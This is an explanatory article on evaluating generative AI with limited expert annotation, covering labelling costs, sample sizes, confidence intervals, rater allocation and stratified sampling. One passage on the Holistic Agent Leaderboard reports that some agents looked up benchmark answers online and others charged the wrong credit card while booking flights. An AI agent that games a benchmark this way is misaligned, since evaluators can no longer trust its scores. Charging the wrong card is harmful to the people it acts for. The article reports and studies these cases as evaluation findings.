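# Measuring AI failures on a limited annotation budget

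## Why is it expensive and slow to have people judge AI outputs?

Evaluating a generative AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, means giving it a set of inputs and recording how often its outputs are bad and what is wrong with them. Producing the outputs is usually easier than judging them. Judging advice to a patient or a draft contract, for example, often requires an expert who charges by the hour. Annotation-efficient evaluation is the study of how to learn as much as possible from a few hours of expert judgment.

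The *target model* is the AI system being evaluated. A *label* is a judgement of one output, such as "failed" or "acceptable", by whoever or whatever counts as the authority. A *rater*, or annotator, is a person who gives labels. Evaluators choose what to label from a *pool* of unlabelled cases, such as last month's customer conversations. The *failure rate* is the share of cases, in the pool or in real use, on which the target model fails. A *failure mode* is a recognisable kind of failure, such as inventing a citation.

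### Counting failures and finding them

Labels can be used to estimate the failure rate or to discover which failure modes exist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, used the same labels for both. Experienced members of each occupation compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, legal memo or slide deck, with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. They judged that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human on 47.6% of deliverables. According to their written reasons, GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions.

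Measuring how often an AI fails and finding new kinds of failure require different samples, though. Estimating a failure rate requires cases that represent the whole pool, including the many where nothing goes wrong. A search for new failures works better on cases where trouble is likely. A tester who spends a week provoking a chatbot may find ten new failure modes without learning whether ordinary users encounter them daily or once a year.

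Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, and the number of failures depends heavily on that decision. OpenAI asked more experts to re-examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and only about 3% were "catastrophic", so the number of failures can change roughly tenfold depending on whether "bad" work counts. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

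### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose the pool holds N cases, and let yᵢ be 1 if the target model fails on case i and 0 if it does not. The true failure rate is

θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Nobody knows θ without labelling everything, so evaluators label some of the cases and compute an estimate, θ̂. Now imagine that they repeat the whole exercise many times with different samples. The estimates scatter, and their *variance* is the average squared distance from their own average. *Bias* is the gap between that average and the truth; an estimate with no such gap is *unbiased*. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits exactly into the other two. Writing E for an average over the repetitions,

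E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²] = bias² + variance

A hypothetical example shows why evaluators care about mean squared error, the sum of variance and squared bias. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. If physicians label 100 randomly chosen outputs, their estimate will be right on average but typically off by about 3 percentage points, for a mean squared error of 9 (in squared points). An automatic checker that labels the entire pool but misses 40% of failures will estimate 6% every time. It has zero variance, but its bias of −4 points gives it a mean squared error of 16, so the physicians' estimate is better. If the physicians can label only 25 outputs, however, their typical error grows to 6 points and their mean squared error to 36, which makes the checker the better choice. Evaluators can estimate the physicians' variance from the labels, but they can't detect the checker's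 bias from its output alone.

A failure rate also depends on which conversations are sampled. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It reported failures in 63% of 100,000 conversations, but in 41.7% of a smaller sample limited to conversations with a single user message. The models and the labelling method were the same. An evaluator who measured the rate in one of these samples and reported it for the other would be off by about twenty percentage points, and labelling more conversations from the wrong sample would not correct the error.

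### Why a new model needs new labels

Experts can diagnose a set of mole photographs once, and their diagnoses then serve as an answer key for any classifier built to label those moles malignant or benign. A generative system has to be judged on the replies it writes. A new model writes a different reply to the same patient, so an expert's judgement of the old reply does not apply to it. Testing M models on N cases therefore takes N expert judgements with an answer key, but N × M when every reply needs a fresh one. A revised prompt or a round of fine-tuning can also change every reply, so each counts as a new model, and M grows faster than the number of product launches.

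Potts and Sudhof needed new labels to find out whether their findings held for current systems, because the WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They gave 2,000 of the old user prompts to four newer models, which produced 8,000 new replies to label. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, so the old labels would have been a poor guide to the new models.

Answer keys still work for generative models when a question has one checkable answer. *CEI* (2026) tests whether models understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Its 300 scenarios took 12 days of human annotation, plus 8 hours for another annotator to settle disputes. Testing seven models on all of them in three prompting styles then took about two and a half hours and cost about $15. Unit tests, which run a piece of code and check its result, serve the same purpose for software.

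Both kinds of check cover only what their author thought of checking. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton-led project that runs AI agents (models that act through tools such as browsers) on nine existing benchmarks with built-in scoring. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the agents' logs and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online and others had charged the wrong credit card while booking flights. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports another finding from the same project: an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks in the original version of one airline customer-service benchmark.

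### What an expert-written rubric saves

A rubric is a compromise between an answer key and fresh expert judgement. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025: 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria from 262 physicians. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe the scheme, each criterion belongs to one conversation and carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and risks. The score for a reply is

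(points of all criteria it meets) / (sum of the positive points available)

For example, a rubric might give +10 for urging emergency care, +5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −8 for recommending too high a dose. A reply that urges emergency care but recommends too high a dose and doesn't ask about duration scores 10 − 8 = 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%.

The physicians' list of what to look for can be reused, but each new reply must still be checked against each item. HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, for this, so the labels come from an AI judge, a model that labels another model's outputs and makes errors of its own. Reusing the rubrics still reduces the work for physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, against 41,180 criteria. It needed no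 new physician grading, and checked the grader on 6,200 existing physician grades.

For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics to evaluate a tool that writes clinical notes. Each rubric took about 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50. A rubric passed only if a model applying it three times always scored its author's favorite note above their least favorite, and 3,060 of 5,797 passed. The team used 1,646 of these, two for each of 823 cases, to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the tool, or 57,610 notes in total. Having an expert read every note once would have taken 4,800 hours, even at five minutes each.

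However, rubrics become less useful as scores rise. Median scores in that project rose from 84% to about 95%, and by the later versions at least a quarter of the scores were perfect, which leaves little room to distinguish good outputs from better ones. Rubrics can also miss errors that their writers did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in HealthBench answers and regraded them. If no criterion covers the planted error, the original and altered answers can get the same score.

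Adapting a benchmark to a new setting also requires experts again. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where emergency numbers, drug formulations and guidelines differ. On the criteria that had changed, plain machine translation of the rubrics led to a different verdict from the adapted version 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% from the noise of grading twice. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same, so most of these differences would not have been visible on a leaderboard. The work took about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen for an initial 80 cases, compared with $60 in fees for commercial models.

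### The bill for one model on GDPval

GDPval's deliverables are too open-ended for a key, and OpenAI still recommends human experts over its own automatic grader. The published comparison used 220 tasks. Each model attempted each task 3 times, and 3 raters judged each attempt:

220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model

Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours, or about a year of full-time work. OpenAI tested seven models. The total may be lower, because raters ranked two or more deliverables at a sitting, and one sitting may have produced several comparisons. If raters typically made three comparisons an hour, evaluating a model would take 660 hours.

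In the paper, the first time a rater graded a given task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, 1,980 hours cost about $94,000. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost, and advertised rates support this. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, states an average of $86 an hour, as Fortune (2026) reported. At that rate, the same hours would cost about $170,000. Of two undated listings by the company, Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer* offers $50 to $140 an hour across many fields, and Mercor's *Medical Expert* offers physicians $130 to $180.

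*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. At the US rate, having physicians rate a benchmark the size of GDPval would cost nearly $400,000 per model. But the rates that platforms advertised for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs.

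Expert judgments are expensive, and they often conflict. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the distance between them, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. By that measure, agreement was 71% among experts and 66% between the automatic grader and the experts. Two raters who chose "model" or "human" at random would agree 50% of the time. The grader's five-point shortfall therefore looks small partly because the experts' own agreement is modest.

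Physicians also disagree when they judge AI outputs. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements, each on whether a reply met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Replacing the harsh or lenient graders would hardly help, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. About 82% was specific to the case and explained by neither the physician nor the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement but accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so clearer cases should help only a little. Because a single expert label is noisy, evaluators often pay several people to judge the same output.

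### Where the weeks go

Annotation takes longer than the hours raters are paid for. CEI's raters needed about a minute per scenario and finished their share in one sitting of roughly an hour, yet the annotation ran for 12 days. Experts take longer to recruit. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years of experience, then a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor screened experts for its own benchmark, with an interview of 30 to 45 minutes followed by a paid assessment of one to two hours.

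Raters then need a common understanding of the task. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers who already had the relevant expertise had two hours of training with five practice cases, followed by a calibration round. Each case involved reading source code and records of an agent's actions and took 68 minutes, so one pass through all 40 takes about 45 hours. Review adds further rounds of work. Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between, before any model attempted it.

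Reading transcripts is the hardest part to speed up. Potts and Sudhof began their WildChat project by hand. They explored the data separately, then each reviewed a sample of 100 conversations to agree on what the failures were. Users posed hard analytical questions, asked for help with complex code, switched languages midway or assumed deep knowledge of pop culture. A reviewer had to find out the right answer before saying whether the chatbot had failed. Potts and Sudhof concluded that reviewing a single transcript thoroughly can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

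User complaints can't substitute for human judges because a monitoring system that waited for complaints would miss most failures. Of the failures in the final data, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. The most common patterns included users who left, replies that addressed a different goal from the one intended, and wrong answers that the model gave with complete confidence and the user accepted.

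These percentages are based on labels from AI models, because the two researchers gave up on reading 100,000 conversations themselves and supervised models instead. Under their direction, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled a trial set of 1,000, compared their disagreements and refined the guidelines. The two models agreed on the type of failure, if any, in 86% of cases when they read the raw conversations, and in 94% when each read only a short summary of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", that models had extracted beforehand. The shared summary probably explains some of the gain, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person who has done the research, so the share of invisible failures is better treated as a strong indication than as a measurement.

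### The cost of running the model

The cost of labelling outputs is separate from the cost of running the target model to produce them. HAL is the standard example of running cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on computation for 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average is under $2 a run, but *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of taking one agent through eight of the project's benchmarks at about $800, and Hugging Face lists up to $2,829 for one agent's pass through a single benchmark. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times to measure this variation would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which says many combinations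 of model and benchmark remain untested because of the expense.

In GDPval, by contrast, judging the outputs cost far more than producing them. OpenAI valued the human professional's work at $361 per task and found GPT-5 to be 474 times cheaper, which implies about 76 cents per deliverable. At that rate, GPT-5's 660 deliverables would have cost about $500 to produce and something like $94,000 to judge.

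This difference affects how an evaluator can save money. When outputs cost cents and judgements cost a day's wages, the evaluator can run the target model on every case in the pool and then choose which answers an expert should read. When agent runs are long and scoring is automatic, that approach would save almost nothing, because nearly all the money is spent on running the agent. The evaluator then has to choose which tasks to run.

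## How many labels does a random sample need, and how many people should judge each case?

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 answers from its customer-service chatbot, and 680 of them are failures. The company doesn't know that the true failure rate is 6.8%. The simplest way to estimate it is uniform random sampling, which gives each answer the same chance of being labelled. Evaluators can work out in advance how precise such a sample will be, so it is the baseline for all more sophisticated methods.

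### What 400 labels buy

A randomly chosen answer has the label 1 (failed) with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Its squared distance from θ is (1 − θ)² if it failed and θ² if it didn't, so the variance of one label is

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

The variances of independent labels add up. The estimate θ̂ is the sum of n labels divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves θ(1 − θ)/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

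SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

With 400 labels, the standard error is √(0.068 × 0.932 / 400), or 1.26 percentage points. Estimates from samples of this size roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, of the true failure rate. An evaluator who found 27 failures in 400 would report 6.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3% to 9.2%.

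To get a chosen margin m, solve for n:

n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / m²

A margin of ±1 point takes about 2,430 labels, six times as many as a margin two and a half times wider, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

The pool is finite, which helps a little. Labelled answers are no longer uncertain, so sampling a large share of the pool reduces the variance by a factor of (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the size of the pool. The requirement falls to

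2,430 / (1 + 2,430/10,000) ≈ 1,960

This reduction applies only to claims about these 10,000 answers. If the company wants to estimate how the chatbot will do next month, it needs the full 2,430 labels, because the log is itself a sample. At five minutes per label, 400 labels take 33 hours of expert time and 1,960 take 163 hours.

The formula also requires a guess at θ, the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure. The cautious guess is 50%, where the variance is largest, and a margin of ±1 percentage point then requires 4,900 labels, even after the finite-pool correction. With a guess of 10%, it requires about 2,570. A small pilot that rules out very high failure rates can therefore save thousands of labels.

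All of this assumes the labels are independent, and logged answers often aren't. If the chatbot misunderstands a customer in its first reply, its next three replies will probably be wrong too. Suppose the 400 answers come from 100 conversations, four from each, and labels within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times larger, so the 400 labels give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. Sampling one answer per conversation avoids most of the problem.

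### Failure modes and model comparisons

Evaluators usually want to know what kinds of failure occur as well as the overall rate. The 400 labels will include about 27 failures. A failure mode that affects 1% of answers, such as inventing a refund policy, will appear about four times. The margin on its rate is ±1 point, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2%. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of the rate, ±0.25 points, takes about 6,090 labels, or 3,780 after the finite-pool correction. The same relative precision on the overall rate takes about 840 labels, or 780 after the correction. Before the correction, a failure that is half as common needs roughly twice as many labels for the same relative precision.

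Breaking results down by topic multiplies the number of labels needed. An evaluator who wants ±2.5 percentage points for each of ten topics needs about 400 labels per topic, or 4,000 in total, if the failure rates are similar.

Comparing two models also takes many labels. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. With failure rates near 6.8%, measuring the difference to ±1 percentage point takes about 4,870 labels per model, or 9,740 in total, which is four times as many as measuring one model's failure rate to the same precision.

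Giving both models the same questions is cheaper. Writing A and B for the two models' labels on a question, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that Var(A − B) is usually close to Var(A), which is about half the variance you would get by giving each model different questions. By that rule of thumb, the comparison above requires 2,430 questions and 4,870 labels.

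The saving from pairing depends on how many failures the two models share. At a 6.8% failure rate, Wang's rule is equivalent to assuming that they share a little over half. If they share no more than expected by chance, pairing saves nothing. If the company is comparing two versions of one chatbot that share 90% of their failures, about 520 questions are enough. Wang's data all come from benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, so an evaluator using a different kind of metric should check the overlap in a pilot.

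Wang also separates two sources of noise, the sampling of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if they answer separate questions, and by 8 points if they are compared question by question on the same ones. Pairing the models and averaging many answers per question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The extra answers take little effort to score with unit tests, but experts would have to label each one.

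### No failures, and other small samples

Sometimes an evaluator finds no failures in n random labels. If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of this is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives θ ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

A sample of 100 with no failures therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 labels with no failures. In the chatbot's case, the upper limit is 3/44, or 6.8%. If the pool contains 680 failures, an evaluator who labels 44 answers has a nearly 5% chance of seeing none of them.

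The usual formula gives misleading intervals here. If the sample contains no failures, θ̂ and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An evaluator who labels 20 of the chatbot's answers has a 24% chance of getting this result. With one failure in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative values.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage also fell short of 95% for bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data.

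The problem is worse for low failure rates, and when the interval misses, it is usually too low, which favours the model. With 100 labels from the chatbot's log, the normal interval contains the true failure rate of 6.8% about 91% of the time. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 8.5% of samples and above it in 0.8%. This happens because a sample with few failures produces both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the lowest estimates tend to have the narrowest intervals.

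Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The standard error here depends on the candidate rate θ instead of the observed one, so it doesn't fall to zero when the sample has no failures. The Bayesian alternative first treats all rates as equally likely. After f failures in n labels, θ follows a Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Both methods take a line or two of code.

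With no failures in 20 labels, both replacements for the normal formula give an upper limit of about 16%. With one failure in 20, Wilson gives 0.9% to 23.6%. With 100 labels from the chatbot's log, the Wilson interval contains the true failure rate about 95% of the time. At 400 labels the methods nearly agree. For 27 failures, Wilson gives 4.7% to 9.6% and the normal formula gives 4.3% to 9.2%. The replacements do no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to keep the normal formula.

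Bowyer and colleagues also found that the standard correction for clustered questions, such as several about one passage, works poorly on small samples. A Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters did better. All of these intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment requires different methods.

### One rater or several?

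Experts disagree about whether an answer failed, which we have ignored so far. A budget of 400 ratings could cover 400 answers with one rater each or 133 answers with three.

Suppose every expert would fail 430 of the chatbot's answers, and one expert in five would fail each of another 1,250. The average expert would then fail 430 + 250 = 680, which is again 6.8%. Some answers are worse than others, so there is variance between cases (B), which is 0.043. Raters also disagree about the same case, and that variance (W) is 0.020. Together they make 0.063, which is θ(1 − θ). The standard error for single ratings therefore already includes rater disagreement, as long as each case gets a randomly chosen rater.

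With K raters on each of n cases, the variance of the average is

(B + W/K) / n

More raters reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both. Let c₀ be the cost of obtaining a case and cᵣ the cost of each rating. A budget C then pays for n = C / (c₀ + K cᵣ) cases, so the variance is

(B + W/K)(c₀ + K cᵣ) / C

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K: B cᵣ K, which rises with K, and W c₀ / K, which falls. Their sum is smallest at

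K = √(W c₀ / (B cᵣ))

Logged answers cost almost nothing to obtain, so c₀ is near zero and the best K is 1 rating per answer. In the example, 400 answers with one rating each give ±2.5 points, while 133 answers with three ratings each give ±3.8. Matching ±2.5 points with three ratings per answer would take about 950 ratings.

Using more than one rater per case can make sense when cases are expensive. Suppose each case is a long agent run that costs $90, and each rating costs $10. The formula gives 2.04, so two raters are best, but they lower the variance by only about 7% compared with one rater on the same budget. Because K has to be a whole number, one rater is best until the formula gives more than about 1.4. GDPval's three graders per attempt are easier to defend than three graders for a chatbot log, since every GDPval task took professionals hours to create and review.

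Medical researchers face the same choice between recruiting more patients and measuring each one more often. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each subject costs 60 units and each measurement 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. The study would cost 12,180 units with one measurement per subject, 8,640 with three and 8,400 with four, so going from one to three saves far more than going from three to four.

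For language systems, the available evidence also favours collecting one rating per item when the goal is an average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating n documents once each with rating half as many twice each. Single ratings consistently produced more stable rankings of the systems.

Even with one rating per case, it helps to split the cases among several raters. If a single person labels all 400 answers, that person's harshness or leniency affects every label, and adding more answers won't average it out. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that this part of the error shrinks only with the number of raters. Suppose the failure rates that individual raters would report typically differ from the average by 2 percentage points. One rater labelling all 400 answers gives a standard error of about 2.4 points,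 while ten raters labelling 40 each give about 1.4.

Evaluators can estimate B and W from a pilot. If two raters label the same cases, W is half the share on which they disagree, which is 4% in the example. A rough figure is enough, because costs change little near the best K. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the idea to AI judges, where the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt also add variance. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. A small pilot was enough to correct the intervals and project which design change would improve precision most.

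### When disagreement is what matters

The case for single ratings applies when the evaluator wants the failure rate an average expert would report. Some people instead define a failure as an answer that most experts would reject. By that definition, only 430 of the chatbot's answers fail, a rate of 4.3%, but single ratings will still give 6.8% on average, however many answers are rated. Having more experts rate each answer reduces this bias. A majority vote would give 5.6% with three raters per answer and 5.0% with five.

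A company might also want to know how opinion is divided, for instance whether an answer offends nobody or a fifth of its readers, and this requires more than one rating per answer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulation to study how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another, and how best to divide those ratings between cases and raters. They fitted statistical models to five sets of human ratings on topics such as toxic comments, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. For each simulated case, they drew K human ratings, K responses from a model A that matched the human distribution exactly, and K responses from a model B with random noise mixed in, so model A was better by design.

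They compared the models by several measures. *Accuracy* is the share of cases on which a model's most common response matches the humans' most common one. *Total variation* measures how far a model's whole spread of responses is from the humans'. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that separated the models at the usual 5% significance level when B was 30% noise, and the number of raters per case that worked best at that budget.

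| Ratings data | Accuracy: total ratings | Raters per case | Total variation: total ratings | Raters per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per case were best in four of the five datasets. A second analysis, which simulated 2,500 ratings modelled on the toxicity data with 20% noise, suggests why. Model A scored higher on accuracy than the noisy model in 86% of simulations with one rating on each of 2,500 cases, 65% with ten ratings on each of 250 cases, and 48% with 50 ratings on each of 50 cases. More responses per case make the noisy model's most common response right more often, which narrows the accuracy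 gap, and having fewer cases makes both scores less stable.

For total variation, many raters per case looked better. An earlier simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), likewise found that up to 100 ratings per case could be the most reproducible use of a budget. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a plain-language summary, concludes that the customary three to five raters are often too few. It recommends more cases for checking a model against the majority vote, and often more than ten raters per case for capturing the range of opinion.

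The second recommendation needs some caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per case covers eight cases, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per case covers one. So few cases are enough in the simulation because they all come from one smooth distribution and model B is noisy on all of them. A real chatbot may fail only on refunds, and a sample of eight cases could easily include none about refunds. The advantage of using more raters was also sometimes small. In the analysis with 20% noise, total variation favoured model A in 86% of simulations with one rating per case and in 87% with 250 ratings per case. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to check their results against newly collected ratings. An evaluator who cares about disagreement could reasonably use single ratings on most of the sample and ten or more raters on a random part of it.

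### Raters who stop checking

Extra labels add little if the raters aren't paying attention. Many annotation tools now show raters an AI model's suggested label to confirm or correct, which makes it tempting to confirm every suggestion without checking.

Raters who do that pass on the AI's bias, which more labels can't reduce. Suppose the AI suggests "acceptable" for 40% of the chatbot's failures and is otherwise right. Raters who catch half of its mistakes will still report a failure rate of 5.4%, and 1,960 of their labels give a worse estimate than 400 careful labels.

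Paying raters for accuracy works less well as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that with any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, including spot checks on randomly chosen cases and bonuses for agreeing with other raters, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For example, suppose careful checking costs a rater $2 worth of effort, and the rater earns a reward for each correct label. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes the outcome in one case in ten, so the reward must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reward must be at least $200.

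Their solution is to plant test items, called sentinels. In a random share of cases, for which the company already knows the correct label, the tool deliberately shows a wrong suggestion. A rater who corrects it earns a bonus. If 10% of cases are sentinels and the bonus is $20, checking raises expected pay by $2 per case, however good the AI is. The company can plant an error in a suggestion or reuse the AI's past mistakes. Past mistakes are harder to recognize as tests because they look exactly like the AI's other mistakes.

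The case for planting some sentinels is strong, but they use up paid work without producing new labels, so there is a best share of them. Yin and colleagues chose that share together with the bonus and the cases to label. To get equally narrow intervals, their method needed about 80% less money than the comparison methods in an experiment based on an election survey, and about 70% less in one based on a protein dataset. The raters were simulated and behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the size of the saving with real raters is unknown. The method also corrects its estimate using the share of AI errors that raters catch, so a company that overestimates its raters' diligence will get a biased estimate.

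### Second opinions that share a bias

Another common safeguard is to have a second person review the label, which helps only if that person would make different mistakes. Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure of a label, and reviewers normally approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Each approval multiplies the odds by four, so three approvals raise the evaluator's confidence from 70% to over 99%. Now suppose all the reviewers prefer longer answers, and this leads them to approve 80% of the wrong labels too. The three approvals then provide no information, and the evaluator should still be 70% sure.

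Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a quality-control method for this problem. It tracks the probability of each combination of whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is present. After each review, it compares the expected costs of accepting the label, buying another review, getting a fresh label, sending the case to an arbiter and leaving it unresolved. It plans several steps ahead because a cheap review may be worth buying only because it helps choose the next step.

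They tested JABER on 40 factual claims, eight of which began with a wrong label. AI models served as all the reviewers. The models that reviewed and relabelled each claim saw the same background note, which could be misleading, while the arbiter looked up the evidence independently. JABER finished with no errors, and a version that ignored shared bias made one. A simple rule of getting a fresh label and calling the arbiter if the two labels differed also made no errors but cost 44% more. A fixed order of steps, planned in advance with the same probabilities, did exactly as well as JABER.

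Forty claims are too few to establish much about accuracy. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 40 is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.5%. The results support using an arbiter with independent information more than they support the elaborate planning.

Yang and colleagues also examined existing AI judgements on LLMBar, a test of whether AI judges agree with human preferences. On its adversarial cases, follow-up judgements supported the initial judgement 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. Buying follow-up judgements cost more than accepting the initial one.

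## How can cases be chosen unevenly without biasing the result?

A uniform sample of 400 of the chatbot's answers contains about 373 that are fine. Evaluators can often predict where failures are more likely, and they can get a better estimate by labeling more answers there. Suppose the company can sort its 10,000 answers into 8,000 easy ones, such as replies about opening hours, and 2,000 hard ones, such as replies about disputed refunds. Unknown to the company, 1% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones are failures. That makes 80 + 600 = 680 failures, the same 6.8% as before.

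Labelling only the suspicious answers and averaging the results greatly overestimates the failure rate. An evaluator who labels 400 suspicious answers will find about 120 failures and report a rate of 30%, more than four times the true rate. Labelling all 2,000 would give the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error. Splitting the labels equally between the two groups reduces the overestimate, but a plain average would still be about 15.5%.

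*Active testing* means choosing cases by how much each label should improve the estimate, and then correcting for the uneven choice. It differs from *active learning*, which chooses the labels that will best train a model. Bias does less harm in training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that removing the bias from actively chosen training data helped simple models such as linear regression but could make neural networks worse, because the bias sometimes offset the network's tendency to overfit. Bias has no such benefit when the goal is only to estimate the failure rate.

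Training and testing also call for different cases. Many active learning methods avoid inherently ambiguous inputs because a model can't learn much from them, but these inputs still cause failures, so a test has to count them. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, tried a popular active learning criterion on a classifier of clothing photos and found that it gave worse estimates than favouring the inputs the classifier was unsure about. Even in training, favouring uncertain cases did worse than random sampling on some datasets that Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk (2020) tested in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning*.

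### Sampling easy and hard answers separately

The oldest solution is *stratified sampling*. The evaluator divides the pool into strata, draws a uniform sample from each, and combines the results according to the strata's true sizes. If W₁ and W₂ are the shares of the pool in the two strata, and θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the failure rates among the labels from each, the estimate is

θ̂ = W₁θ̂₁ + W₂θ̂₂

Each θ̂ₕ is right on average for its own stratum, so the weighted sum is right on average for the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this holds for any division into strata and any allocation with at least one label per stratum. Bad predictions can therefore make the estimate noisy but not biased.

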